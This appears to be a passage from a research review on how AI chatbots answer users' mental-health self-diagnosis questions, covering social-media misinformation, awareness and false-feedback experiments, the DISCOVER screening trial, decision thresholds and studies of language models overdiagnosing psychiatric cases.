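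If the cycle works roughly as Schenkel describes, the assistant shouldn't offer fresh reassurance a fourth time. It could say that the new detail doesn't change its earlier answer, point out that the reassurance seems to wear off quickly, and help the user decide what would be a good reason to see a doctor. It should also avoid promising certainty. Schenkel cites evidence that health searches affect people more when they find uncertainty hard to bear, and such a person will soon find a reason to doubt a claim like "you definitely don't have bipolar disorder." This advice is based on how psychologists understand health anxiety, and it still needs testing with chatbots.

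### What people see before they ask

People who ask a chatbot about ADHD or autism have often already seen a good deal about it on social media. *Quality, reliability and misinformation in mental health and neurodivergence content* (Carter, Gracey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on the accuracy of such posts. According to The Star's *ADHD and autism ‘misrepresented’ on social media, study finds* (2026), the review covered 27 studies of 5,057 posts, and misinformation rates ranged from 0% to 56.9%. The highest figure applies only to YouTube videos about claustrophobia.

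Inaccurate videos about ADHD and autism are still common on TikTok, where Disability Scoop's *Autism Misinformation Widespread On Social Media, Study Finds* (2026) puts the rate at 52% for ADHD and 41% for autism. On YouTube Kids, 8.9% of ADHD videos and none of the anxiety and depression videos were inaccurate. The University of East Anglia, where some of the reviewers work, attributes these lower rates to stricter moderation.

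The TikTok percentages match those from individual earlier studies, so they probably reflect a few hundred videos at most. For the ADHD figure, the psychiatrist Anthony Yeung and his colleagues rated 100 popular videos. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), they did not count videos about the creators' personal experiences as misleading. Yeung told the newspaper that the platform makes the problem worse, because a viewer who likes one misleading video gets another.

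Karasavva, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *A double-edged hashtag*, recorded the 100 most viewed TikTok videos under the ADHD hashtag on one day in January 2023 and kept 98, which had nearly half a billion views in total. Two clinical psychologists, each with more than twenty years' experience of ADHD, checked every claim about symptoms against the DSM. They judged that 48.7% of the claims described an ADHD symptom, a generous count because only one of them had to accept a claim. Of the remaining claims, 68.5% seemed to at least one of them to describe normal human experience, which is about a third of all the claims.

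A claim can fail this check and still be true. A creator who says "my ADHD makes me do this" may be describing their own life accurately, and some of the failed claims were about difficulties, such as poor working memory, that are strongly linked to ADHD but aren't in the manual. Viewers can be misled if they use the video as a test, because an experience that most people share is weak evidence of ADHD. Only 1.4% of the videos acknowledged that people without ADHD might have the same experience.

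In a second study, Karasavva's team surveyed 843 Canadian undergraduates, of whom 421 had diagnosed themselves with ADHD, 198 had a formal diagnosis and 224 had neither. On average, the students thought 34% of the general population could be diagnosed with ADHD, while the researchers put the actual rate among adults at 3% to 7%. Those who watched more ADHD videos gave higher estimates, though the videos may not be the cause.

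Someone who believes the 34% figure will trust a positive screen too much. At a base rate of 3%, positive results from the test in the earlier example are right 22% of the time, but to this person they would seem to be right 82% of the time. An assistant can correct this mistake in one sentence by saying how common the condition is.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they did or didn't have ADHD. They then watched ten of the videos, five that the psychologists had rated highly and five they had rated poorly, and rated their confidence again. About half chose to watch a further video in which one of the psychologists explained the ratings. Among these students, those without ADHD became less confident that they didn't have it after the ten videos (from 5.15 to 4.77) and regained most of that confidence after the explanation (5.06). The confidence of those who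 had diagnosed themselves went from 4.49 to 4.60 after the ten videos and was 4.62 after the explanation.

These changes are small, and the study had no comparison group that watched something else. If they are real, they suggest that an expert's correction helps people who haven't settled on a label but does little for people who have. An assistant would then have more influence over a user who asks "could this be ADHD?" than over one who says they have it.

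People sometimes see these videos without searching for them. In *How "Dr. TikTok" Suggests a Diagnosis*, the psychiatrist Chris Aiken (2026) summarises a 2026 study by C. Petronis that tested what TikTok would recommend to someone who never searched for ADHD or autism. The researcher opened a new account and let the algorithm choose videos for two months. It recommended 467 about ADHD, autism or neurodivergence. Many of the 100 with the most engagement addressed the viewer as "you" and treated everyday habits, such as preferring small spoons, as signs of a condition, and many dismissed experts.

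The study used one account, so it can't show what most people see. TikTok also recommends videos based partly on how long someone watches, so a researcher who lingers on ADHD videos will probably get more of them. But the study does show that a platform can introduce a diagnosis to someone who never asked about it, and a chatbot can do this too. If a user asks for help with a messy inbox and the assistant replies that this "can be a sign of ADHD", the assistant has started the self-diagnosis. It should have much stronger evidence than a messy inbox before raising a possible disorder unprompted. Some symptoms do justify raising one, such as a week of almost no sleep and boundless energy.

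### A trial of ADHD awareness

The best evidence that information alone can produce false self-diagnoses comes from *Inform and do no harm* (Sandra, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial at the University of Toronto Scarborough. The 215 participants were aged 18 to 25 and had no psychiatric diagnosis. The researchers excluded anyone who scored 18 or more out of 24 on the six-question ASRS.

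Small groups of participants attended one of three half-hour workshops, believing they were helping the university evaluate health education. One workshop, about sleep, served as the comparison. Another, about ADHD, used material from popular advocacy organisations, including a list of "hidden signs" and a video of a well-known advocate describing her diagnosis. It ended with a writing exercise in which participants considered whether their own experiences might mean they had ADHD.

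The third workshop covered the same ADHD material but began with ten minutes on the nocebo effect, in which symptoms appear, worsen or are misread because a person expects them. The lecturer explained that healthy people who expect a disorder can reinterpret normal experiences as signs of it. According to the University of Toronto's *ADHD awareness may increase false self-diagnosis among young adults*, the lecturer also said that tiredness, irritability and poor concentration are common among undergraduates. In the writing exercise, these participants had to think of other possible causes for their symptoms.

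Everyone rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before the workshop, right after it and a week later. The table shows the share who chose 3 or higher.

| Workshop | Before | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD with the nocebo lesson | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep | 29% | 27% | 30% |

The ADHD group's self-diagnosis scores were 0.80 standard deviations higher than the sleep group's straight after the workshop and 0.50 higher a week later. These are large effects for thirty minutes of teaching. With the nocebo lesson, the difference fell to 0.45 straight after the workshop and 0.16 a week later, and the later difference was not distinguishable from zero. Reported ADHD symptoms did not rise in either group.

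The word "self-diagnosis" slightly overstates what happened. The typical participant in the ADHD workshop moved from 1, strong disagreement, to 3, the middle of the scale. Most had probably become unsure rather than convinced. More than a quarter of the participants had already chosen 3 or higher before any teaching.

A few participants may have had ADHD, because the researchers set the ASRS threshold at 18 instead of the usual 14 to avoid excluding people whom the questionnaire wrongly flags. But a few real cases could not account for a doubling, and participants with higher ASRS scores at the start were no more likely than the others to increase their self-diagnosis rating.

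The university's summary overstates the result when it says that the nocebo lesson had made the false self-diagnoses disappear after a week. It's safer to say that the lesson greatly reduced them. The confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from −0.06 to 0.38, so a modest effect could well have persisted. When the researchers also estimated results for people who hadn't completed the study, the remaining effect was 0.26 and clearly above zero.

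The finding on symptoms is less certain than the finding on labels. The researchers shortened the period the ASRS covers from six months to one week, which may have made the questionnaire worse at detecting change, so they limit their conclusions about symptoms.

Sandra and colleagues suggest adapting the lesson for chatbots. In a conversation, it would have to be cut to a sentence or two, such as, "Many people recognise themselves in lists of ADHD symptoms, because most of us lose focus sometimes, and once you start looking for signs you notice more of them." But the lesson had several parts, and the trial can't show which ones worked. Learning about the nocebo effect may have mattered less than thinking of other causes, which an assistant already encourages whenever it names alternatives.

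Nobody knows whether the lesson would talk people who do have ADHD out of a correct suspicion, because the researchers tried to exclude people who were likely to have it. Dasha Sandra, who led the trial, told the university that ADHD remains underdiagnosed in women and adults, and that nobody should be discouraged from seeking help. An assistant that uses this kind of explanation should therefore follow it with questions about the user's history.

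### When information changes symptoms too

*The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts*, by Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues, reviewed 11 experiments from 2010 to 2025, including this trial. It found that general information about a disorder tended to change the labels people used but not the symptoms they reported, whereas false information about a person's own symptoms could raise the reported symptoms as well.

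Three other experiments gave people general information. In one, 654 people saw a social media post by someone with anxiety, which described anxiety as either normal and common or rare and severe. Those who saw it described as normal and common were more likely to say they might have an anxiety disorder, now or in the future, but on average they reported no more anxiety. In another, 293 people read either a broad or a narrow definition of trauma and then watched a violent film clip. Those who read the broad definition were more likely to call the clip a trauma but were no more distressed by it. In the third, which had only 60 participants, people who read that food addiction was scientifically proven were more likely to think they had it than people who read that it was a myth, but they didn't eat differently.

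The experiments on personal feedback had different results. In one, participants filled in a symptom questionnaire, and the researchers secretly raised some of their scores for emotional distress. A week later, the researchers showed participants their answers, including the altered ones, and asked them to explain their scores. Participants accepted the altered scores as their own, and after another week they were more likely to report those symptoms than ones whose scores hadn't been changed. A similar experiment, in which a computer gave the inflated feedback, found the same kind of result within one session.

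*Randomized Feedback About Diagnosis Influences Statistical and Clinical Significance* (2015) describes a small experiment on whether false feedback changes how people rate their own ADHD symptoms. All 54 participants had scored below the threshold on the Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale (ASRS). When they took it again a week later, their forms gave their earlier result as "positive" or "negative", or gave no result. Ten people now scored in the clinical range, and eight of them had received the false "positive". If the three groups were the same size, that is 8 of the 18 people given a "positive" result, compared with 2 of the other 36.

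This result matters for anyone who relies on a screening questionnaire. If an assistant tells a user that they seem to have ADHD and then offers the ASRS, the remark may raise the user's score. The user then takes the score to a doctor, who can't know that the remark came before the questionnaire. An assistant that uses a questionnaire should offer it before giving any opinion.

False feedback about the body seems to work in a similar way. People report more anxiety when researchers tell them something untrue about their heart rate, and the effect is larger in those with panic disorder, social anxiety or many obsessive-compulsive symptoms. Users who already have a mental health problem may therefore be the most vulnerable to a careless answer.

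### Reasons for caution about these experiments

Foulkes and colleagues point out that some of these results may show only that participants repeated what they had just been told, for example that anxiety is common. Participants may also guess what the researcher wants and try to provide it.

This criticism is strongest against the trauma and food addiction experiments, in which the reading material practically gave participants the answer. It's weaker against the ADHD trial, because participants thought they were evaluating workshops, only 6% became suspicious of the cover story, and the effect lasted a week. A version of it also applies to the false-feedback experiments. Someone who believes they rated their distress as a 4 last week may write 4 again to be consistent, without feeling any worse. All these experiments measured symptoms by self-report, so they can't show whether people felt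 worse or only answered differently.

Labels and symptoms are also harder to separate than the short version suggests. In the anxiety experiment, people who liked or identified with the person in the post tended to report more symptoms. Other researchers told people about "wind turbine syndrome", a condition with no scientific basis, and then played them wind farm sounds. These people reported worse mood and more anxiety than others who heard the same sounds after a biological explanation. General information may increase symptoms when it gives people something specific to expect.

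Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the prevalence inflation hypothesis in 2023 as an explanation for the rise in reported mental health problems. It holds that awareness efforts help some people recognise a real problem but lead others to interpret mild distress as a disorder. Those people may then change their behaviour, for instance by avoiding whatever makes them nervous, and develop more symptoms over time. The experiments support the idea that people relabel their distress, but they hardly test whether the label then produces symptoms, since most followed people for a week at most.

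The closest thing to a long-term test comes from schools. Foulkes and colleagues describe a trial of 12,166 pupils in 153 schools in which lessons on mental health awareness led to more anxiety and low mood nine to twelve months later. On average, though, school mental health programmes in general seem to produce small, short-lived improvements. The researchers don't know why some programmes do harm.

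Foulkes and colleagues, citing an early version of the ADHD trial, write that people with a less stable sense of self were more likely to diagnose themselves after the workshop. The published version reports no such effect, so designers shouldn't rely on this claim to identify who is most easily influenced.

### Why a chatbot's answer may act like personal feedback

A chatbot can give general information about a condition or personalised feedback about a user's symptoms. Suppose a user writes, "I often drift off in long meetings." If the assistant replies that inattention is a symptom of ADHD, it has given general information, as a leaflet would. If it replies, "The way you drift off in meetings is a classic sign of ADHD," it has interpreted the user's own experience. Foulkes and colleagues mention asking a chatbot to infer one's symptoms as a form of personalised feedback that might affect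 anxiety and distress.

An answer that exaggerates the user's symptoms most closely resembles the experiments, in which researchers secretly raised people's scores. An assistant that tries to sound understanding may turn "I often drift off in long meetings" into "your constant struggle to focus". The user then reads a worse account of their symptoms than they gave, presented as a summary of their own words. An assistant can avoid this by keeping to the user's own description of how often something happens and how bad it is.

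Participants in the experiments believed they were seeing a record of their own answers or a measurement of their own heart, whereas a chatbot user can see what they typed and object to the summary, so the effect should be weaker. But a conversation can also last an hour, and the assistant can respond to each of the user's doubts, which a written score can't do. None of the experiments in the review used a chatbot, so it's unclear which of these differences matters more.

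A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could have people describe their week to a chatbot, randomly give them either general information or an interpretation of their symptoms, and measure their beliefs and symptoms some weeks later. They would need to include people who have the disorder, because an answer that prevents false self-diagnoses by making everyone doubt themselves would do a different kind of harm.

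## Judging what a label does to help-seeking and daily life

One argument for accepting a self-diagnosis, even a doubtful one, is that people must recognise a problem before they look for help with it. Researchers have tested this mainly with depression. Recognition seems to come before help-seeking, but telling people they may be depressed has done little to get them into treatment. A label can also change how people explain their difficulties and what they expect of the future, whether or not they see a clinician.

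### From recognising an illness to seeking care

Schomerus, Stolzenburg and colleagues (2018), in *Stigma as a barrier to recognizing personal mental illness and seeking help*, followed 188 adults in Germany who had a mental illness, mostly depression, and were not in treatment. They recruited participants through advertisements that described the symptoms of depression in everyday words, then confirmed each person's disorder with a diagnostic interview. Participants rated five statements about whether their current problems might be signs of a mental illness. They also said how much they needed help and how likely they were to seek it. Three and six months later, the researchers asked whether they had sought help.

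Participants who saw themselves as mentally ill felt more need for help. Those who felt more need were more likely to plan to see a mental health professional, and those who planned to were more likely to have contacted one. The coefficients for these three links were 0.32, 0.38 and 0.31. The first means that someone one standard deviation higher on self-identification was about a third of a standard deviation higher on felt need. The product of the three, which estimates the link from self-identification to contact through all these steps, is only 0.04. Self-identification was also directly linked to planning to see a professional, so its full effect is somewhat larger, but a person can see themselves as ill and still not go. For family doctors, the link between planning a visit and making one was not statistically significant.

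About two thirds of the participants sought professional help within six months, usually from a family doctor. The study itself may have prompted some of them to do so, since the first interview averaged well over two hours. Participants were not randomly assigned to see themselves as ill, so something else, such as previous treatment, could explain part of the pattern. And because everyone in the study had a disorder, the results don't show how false labels affect people.

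Recognising a disorder in somebody else seems to matter even less. *Influence of mental health literacy on help-seeking behaviour for mental health problems*, a study of young adults in Switzerland, found that people who could correctly name depression or schizophrenia in a written case were no more likely to seek help later.

### What follows a campaign or an online test

Foulkes and colleagues cite Bell Let's Talk, an annual campaign by the Canadian telecommunications company Bell, as evidence that awareness leads to care. In February 2012, Bell began donating money for each retweet of the campaign's message. *Youth Mental Health Services Utilization Rates After a Large-Scale Social Media Campaign* (Booth, 2018) examined about 5.66 million mental health visits by people aged 10 to 24 in Ontario between 2006 and 2015. It compared the trend before and after April 2012 to allow two months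 for people to get an appointment.

The results are more mixed than Foulkes and colleagues suggest. Among 10- to 17-year-olds, visits did not jump after the campaign but began to grow faster. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the monthly rate of visits to family doctors immediately fell by nearly 3 per 1,000 people, and then grew faster than before only among women. Visits for colds and similar infections did not change, so young people had probably not just started going to the doctor more often in general. But Booth had no comparison province without the campaign, and anything else that began to affect teenagers' mental health around 2012 could have produced the same pattern.

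Online screening tools come closer to what a chatbot does. In *Impact of online mental health screening tools on help-seeking*, Jacobson, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2022) used search records to study 126,060 people who reached such a tool through Bing. They compared people's later searches, including those about self-diagnosis, care and suicide, across tools with different content. People who used tools that referred them to in-person care were more likely to make later searches that suggested suicidal intent, as Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues note in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (2025). Those tools may have attracted people who were already more unwell, so the finding doesn't mean the referrals were harmful. Search records also can't show whether someone who looked up a therapist went to see one.

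### The DISCOVER trial

The German DISCOVER trial avoided these problems by randomly choosing who would learn their result (Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues, 2024, *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening*). It was advertised as an online study of stress and well-being, and 4,878 people completed the PHQ-9. Of these, 1,178 scored 10 or more and had not been diagnosed with or treated for depression in the past year.

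A third of these people received no result. Another third read that they had significant depressive symptoms and should see a professional for a diagnosis. They also got basic information about depression and its treatment, and a link for booking an appointment within two weeks. The last third got the same advice adapted to their own answers, with their symptoms listed and the information fitted to their health insurance, location and preferred treatment. Six months later, the groups had hardly diverged:

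| Outcome after six months | No result | Standard feedback | Tailored feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in PHQ-9 score (scale of 0 to 27) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Received a diagnosis of depression | 13% | 16% | 17% |
| Started psychotherapy or antidepressants | 25% | 29% | 28% |
| Sought help from a doctor or mental health professional | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Looked for information | 54% | 54% | 56% |

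None of these differences is statistically significant. The trial is stronger evidence about symptoms than about care, because the researchers chose its size to detect a difference in symptoms. In the two feedback groups combined, 46.7% of people sought professional help, compared with 41.2% of those who got no result. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a decrease of 1 percentage point to an increase of 12, so feedback may have prompted a few people to seek help.

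Sikorski and colleagues later checked whether the feedback had done harm. A month after the test, thoughts of death or self-harm had become more frequent for 12.3% of people who got the standard feedback, 8.1% of those who got the tailored version and 6.4% of those who got no result. The difference between standard feedback and no result was statistically significant, but it was one of sixteen comparisons, so it could be due to chance. It had disappeared by six months. The finding is still a reason to offer support when giving someone a worrying result.

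### Why being told can change so little

In *Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback*, Sikorski (2025) points out that 86% of participants already thought they might be depressed, so they learned little new from the result. Only about a third clicked on anything in the feedback.

Everyone in the trial, including the group that got no result, answered nine questions about depression, and most had a diagnostic interview by telephone a few days later. Sikorski interviewed 26 participants after the trial, and several said that the questions had made them notice symptoms they had been playing down. The trial therefore measured the effect of receiving a result on people who had already thought about their symptoms.

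After getting a result, the user also still has to do the hardest part, which is to contact a stranger and describe the problem. Sikorski contrasts DISCOVER with her research group's trials in medical settings, where patients completed the questionnaire in a waiting room and received a similar result on paper. Feedback in those trials improved communication with the doctor and led more people to start treatment. Those patients already had an appointment, and they may have taken the questionnaire as a sign that the doctor was willing to discuss mental health.

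Many people's symptoms improve without treatment, and volunteers often join such a study when they feel particularly bad, so average scores would probably fall even without feedback. Feedback could lower them further only by getting more people into treatment or by changing what they did for themselves. If it led an extra 4 people in 100 to start treatment, and treatment lowered their scores by 5 points more than time alone, the average for the whole group would fall by only another 0.2 points, which a trial of this size could not detect.

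People's beliefs about whether they might be depressed predicted who started treatment. *Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening?* (Klee, Sikorski and colleagues, 2025) analysed 871 of the DISCOVER participants. At the start, 41% answered "yes" when asked whether they could imagine that they were currently depressed. Of those, 35.8% started treatment within six months, compared with 20.4% of the others. The link remained after the researchers allowed for severity, earlier diagnoses and whether an interviewer had found major depression.

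People who thought treatment could help them were also more likely to start it. Scoring three points higher on the ten-point scale for this belief was associated with about the same increase in the odds as believing one was depressed. An assistant that only discusses whether the label fits may therefore neglect something equally important. But the DISCOVER feedback also explained treatments, and it didn't noticeably increase treatment use. Either a page of information doesn't change such beliefs, or the people who hold them were already closer to getting help.

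*Do Online Mental Health Services Improve Help-Seeking for Young People?*, a systematic review, describes two earlier trials that also found no increase in help-seeking, one of electronic cards with information about depression and the other of an online self-help programme. In a study without a comparison group, however, 75.4% of students said that an online screening tool had strengthened their decision to see a professional. A developer who asks users whether an assistant encouraged them to get help could mistake similar answers for evidence that it increased help-seeking.

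None of these trials tested a chatbot. Unlike a page of feedback, a chatbot can ask what is stopping the user from booking an appointment, and help them write to the doctor and plan what to say in the first minute of the visit. We don't know whether this gets more people into care.

### What a correct label does

People who correctly identify their disorder can benefit considerably even before they see a clinician. A student with undiagnosed ADHD may stop thinking of herself as lazy, find study methods that suit her, and meet others with the same trouble. Underhill and Foulkes list these benefits, but note that the case for them rests largely on speculation and on research into formal diagnoses. Universities and employers may still require a formal diagnosis before they provide extra exam time or other adjustments.

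The interviews from DISCOVER give some direct evidence of relief. Participants described feeling less alone, having an explanation at last, and learning that their problem was serious and not imagined. Others felt sad, or blamed themselves for not taking their problem seriously sooner. A few said the questions had brought back distressing memories that took a lot of effort to deal with. The 26 interviewees had all stayed in the trial for six months and agreed to be interviewed, so people who benefited may be overrepresented.

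Even a correct label can do harm. Foulkes and colleagues report that a formal diagnosis can help adolescents understand themselves and feel that their difficulties are legitimate, but can also make them feel cut off from others or lead to self-stigma, in which people apply society's low opinion of a condition to themselves. Prejudice can keep people from accepting a label that fits. Schomerus and colleagues found that participants who supported restrictions on people with mental illness, such as barring them from public office, were less likely to see their own problems as an illness. Those who blamed people for their mental illness felt less need for help.

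### What a false label does

A false label can bring the same relief as a correct one, so a user's relief isn't evidence that the label is right. A false label may also bring some practical benefits, since a regular bedtime can help someone who doesn't have ADHD.

The main harm of a wrong label is that the person stops looking for the actual cause. Someone who blames ADHD for poor concentration may spend a year on planners and apps while the sleep apnoea causing it goes untreated. Psychologists also worry that people who wrongly see ordinary distress as a disorder will feel less able to cope with it.

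Foulkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which a false label changed what people did. Women completed two computer tasks that supposedly measured how prone they were to food addiction, and the researchers gave them made-up results. Those told they had a strong tendency then ate fewer calories than those told it was weak. In a follow-up study, those told they had a strong tendency worried more about their diet and chose to spend less time around the food, which may explain why they ate less. Eating less for an afternoon may do no harm, but the result shows that people can act on a false label almost immediately.

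### What people believe about causes and recovery

The effect of a label also depends on the explanation that comes with it. In another experiment that Foulkes and colleagues review, people with depressive symptoms took a fake but convincing biological test. The researchers told some that a chemical imbalance in the brain had caused their depression, and told the others that they had no such imbalance. Those told they had an imbalance were more pessimistic about recovery and less confident in managing low moods. They also found medication more credible than psychotherapy.

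The researchers in this experiment varied the supposed cause of the depression, so the pessimism came from the explanation, not from the word "depression". An assistant can make the same mistake if it tries to relieve a user's guilt by saying that their brain is simply "wired differently" or short of a chemical, because this can suggest that the user's own efforts won't help.

A more hopeful message seems to have a modest effect in the other direction. In a third experiment, participants read Twitter posts that presented mental health symptoms as changeable and treatable, posts that presented them as permanent, or posts on unrelated subjects. Those who read the hopeful posts were more likely than either of the other groups to believe that people have some control over their symptoms, and less likely to see mental health problems as permanent. The groups didn't differ in mood or in their beliefs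 about how long problems last or how well treatment works. The experiment measured beliefs about mental health problems in general, so we can't tell from it whether anyone became more hopeful about their own problems or sought help.

The idea of recovery suits depression better than autism or ADHD, which are usually lifelong. Users who diagnose themselves with autism or ADHD may benefit more from hearing that support can make particular difficulties easier.

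### Taking a self-diagnosis to a clinician

Underhill and Foulkes summarise a review of how people see online self-diagnosis of physical illness. Patients said it helped them prepare for an appointment, because they knew what to ask and could use the limited time better. But clinicians have complained for decades that patients who arrive with a conflicting opinion make their work harder.

Both effects are likely in mental health, where the clinician depends more on the patient's own account. A patient who says "I have executive dysfunction" gives the clinician a conclusion to check without the evidence behind it, such as having missed three rent payments despite having the money. That evidence could support several diagnoses, so an assistant that helps a user prepare for an appointment should help them write down examples, including any that don't fit the label.

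The clinician may also not know where the label came from, because most of the young chatbot users in the survey by McBain and colleagues had not told anyone about their use. If a patient mentions it, the clinician can ask what the chatbot said and whether it influenced the patient's answers. The waiting-room trials suggest that a possible label can improve the conversation when patient and clinician both know how it arose. Little research has yet examined what happens when the label comes from a chatbot.

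### Whether chatbots replace professional care

The best evidence on how chatbots fit with other support comes from a survey of 24,132 students in England in early 2025. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, found that 662 students (2.7%) had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year. Of the users who rated this support, 55.9% found it helpful and 12.8% found it unhelpful. When asked about further support, 63.2% said they would have liked more.

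In the same year, 92.1% of these students also had some other kind of support, such as a friend, a school counsellor or a website, and 46.1% had used health or social services. Only 52 students had used a chatbot alone. Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that chatbots supplement other support rather than replace it.

That conclusion is reasonable for the group as a whole, but the survey didn't record whether students saw a counsellor or used a chatbot first. A student who saw a counsellor in October and asked a chatbot about bipolar disorder in March would count as using both, even if the chatbot's answer had persuaded her not to see a doctor. The students who wanted more help were also more likely to be lonely or to have harmed themselves, so their answers may reflect how much help they needed more than any failing of the chatbot.

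The American survey has the same limitation. Among young people who had discussed their mental health with a doctor in the past six months, 27.7% had used a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% of all respondents. Chatbots may have led some of them to the doctor, or people with more serious problems may use every kind of help they can find.

To learn whether chatbots affect who seeks care, researchers would have to follow users over time, or randomly vary how an assistant answers and check who sees a clinician. No such study seems to exist for self-diagnosis. Until one does, developers shouldn't assume either that a chatbot keeps people from care or that it leads them to it.

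### Comparing the two errors

An assistant can do serious harm by wrongly doubting a label, which may leave a disorder untreated, or by wrongly supporting one, which the user may then act on. Nearly half of the DISCOVER participants had recently thought about death or self-harm, and such thoughts need a response whether or not the person has depression. Someone with unrecognised bipolar disorder may receive an antidepressant on its own, which can trigger a manic episode in some people.

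Some people with a false label start treatment, so a clinic visit doesn't reliably correct the mistake. Sikorski and colleagues report that in each group of the trial, between 7.2% and 8.3% of participants started treatment although an interviewer had found no major depression. These rates look low because they appear to be shares of all participants. In Klee and colleagues' figures, 64 of the 327 people without major depression started treatment, or about 20%, compared with 31% of those who had it. Some of the 64 may have needed treatment for anxiety or another problem, and feedback did not make treatment more common among people without major depression.

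How sure an assistant needs to be depends on how harmful each error is. Let *p* be the probability that the user has the disorder, *M* the harm of missing it and *F* the harm of acting on a false label. Acting on the label then does less harm on average when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the action is to suggest an assessment, *F* is fairly small. It consists mainly of the user's time and money, some worry, and an appointment that someone else on the waiting list could have had. If missing ADHD were nine times as harmful as an unnecessary assessment, suggesting an assessment would be worthwhile at any probability of ADHD above 10%. The rate of true cases at the Yorkshire clinic, 12.5%, is just above that.

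Confirming the label requires much more certainty. The assistant can already suggest an assessment without confirming anything, so *M* now covers only the extra benefit of hearing "you have ADHD". DISCOVER gives little reason to think that hearing this would bring more people into care. *F* is larger, because a user who feels certain may skip the assessment, overlook another cause or seek medication. If *F* were three times *M*, the assistant would need to be at least 75% sure. The ratios are only illustrations, but they show how the same 12.5% chance can justify suggesting an assessment but not confirming the diagnosis.

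*M* should also include only harm that recognition could prevent. Foulkes and colleagues imagine three women who each conclude from an awareness campaign that they are depressed. The first is right and gets treatment that works, so the campaign has clearly helped her. The second is also right, but treatment is unavailable or doesn't work. It's unclear whether she is better off for knowing. The third has low mood without depression, and the label may leave her feeling less able to improve it. When a user faces a two-year wait, an assistant can make recognition more useful by suggesting something that would help in the meantime, whether or not the label is right.

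## Knowing how far a model's own diagnosis can be trusted

After an assistant asks about childhood, sleep and drug use, it still has to interpret the answers. Language models are fairly good at diagnosing a complete written case, though they tend to name too many disorders. They do worse when they have to get the facts by questioning a person, and people often leave a conversation without the right answer even when the chatbot has mentioned it.

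### How a model arrives at a diagnosis

A language model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It learned which continuations are likely from textbooks, case reports, forum posts and other text, where particular complaints often appear near the names of particular disorders. If a user mentions lost keys, missed deadlines and interrupting people, "ADHD" becomes a likely continuation. The model can suggest ADHD without checking the full criteria or considering how common the disorder is, although a prompt can get it to do both. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, and their answers depend partly on those steps.

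Researchers often test models on vignettes, which are short written cases. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found 29 studies of screening and diagnosis. Thirteen used vignettes or other simulations, and 14 analysed existing material such as hospital notes and interview transcripts. Only two gathered new responses from people.

Vignettes, like the case descriptions in Levine and Mehrotra's experiment, are easier to diagnose than real people because someone has already picked out the relevant facts. A user who suspects depression may never mention the two weeks when they barely slept and emptied a savings account, because they felt good at the time.

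### Too many diagnoses

*Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on teaching cases from a companion book to the DSM. There were 93 cases, and the researchers used some to refine their prompts and the rest for the final test, according to *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026). When the researchers simply asked for diagnoses, GPT-4o did best and found 76.7% of the correct ones. But only 40.4% of the diagnoses it gave were correct (its positive predictive value), which is about 1.5 wrong diagnoses for each right one.

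The researchers then had the models follow decision trees they had adapted from a DSM handbook on telling disorders apart. They asked the models a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted a certain time, instead of asking for a diagnosis, and the answers led towards a diagnosis or away from it. GPT-4o's positive predictive value rose to 65.3%, or about one wrong diagnosis for every two right ones, but the share of correct diagnoses it found fell to 70.9%.

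Suppose a set of cases contains 100 correct diagnoses. At these rates, asking the model directly would produce about 77 right diagnoses and 113 wrong ones, and the trees would produce about 71 right and 38 wrong. The trees would miss about six more correct diagnoses but make about 75 fewer wrong ones.

A chatbot's decision tree would need a third answer, "unknown", that prompts the assistant to ask the user. If a vignette doesn't mention symptoms before age twelve, "no" is a reasonable answer, because the author would probably have included them. In a conversation, the same omission may only mean that nobody has asked.

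All three of these models are now several generations old. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on 106 cases from the same book, with 163 correct diagnoses in total. It also tested a check in which the model compared its diagnoses two at a time and decided whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other.

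| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Missed | Wrong for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 124 | 133 | 39 | 1.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the check | 121 | 79 | 42 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 125 | 108 | 38 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1, with the check | 120 | 72 | 43 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | 127 | 86 | 36 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the check | 121 | 67 | 42 | 0.55 |
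| o3-pro, asked directly | 135 | 48 | 28 | 0.36 |
| o3-pro, with the check | 126 | 40 | 37 | 0.32 |

The two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro, overdiagnosed less than the other two. The check improved the positive predictive value overall, but it did little for the best model, o3-pro, where it removed eight wrong diagnoses and nine right ones. Sarma and colleagues caution that the steps a reasoning model writes out may not be what produced its answer, so a convincing explanation doesn't show that a diagnosis is right.

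One of the 106 patients had no disorder, and every model diagnosed that patient with one. A single case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and the prompt described the patient as having "one or more" diagnoses. But users also assume they have a disorder when they ask, "Which disorder do I have?"

The positive predictive values are probably too high for chatbot users, as the researchers warn, because nearly every patient in the book had a disorder. Suppose a model names one disorder for every user and is right for 76% of those who have a disorder. If only half of the users have a disorder, the model will be right for 38% of all users.

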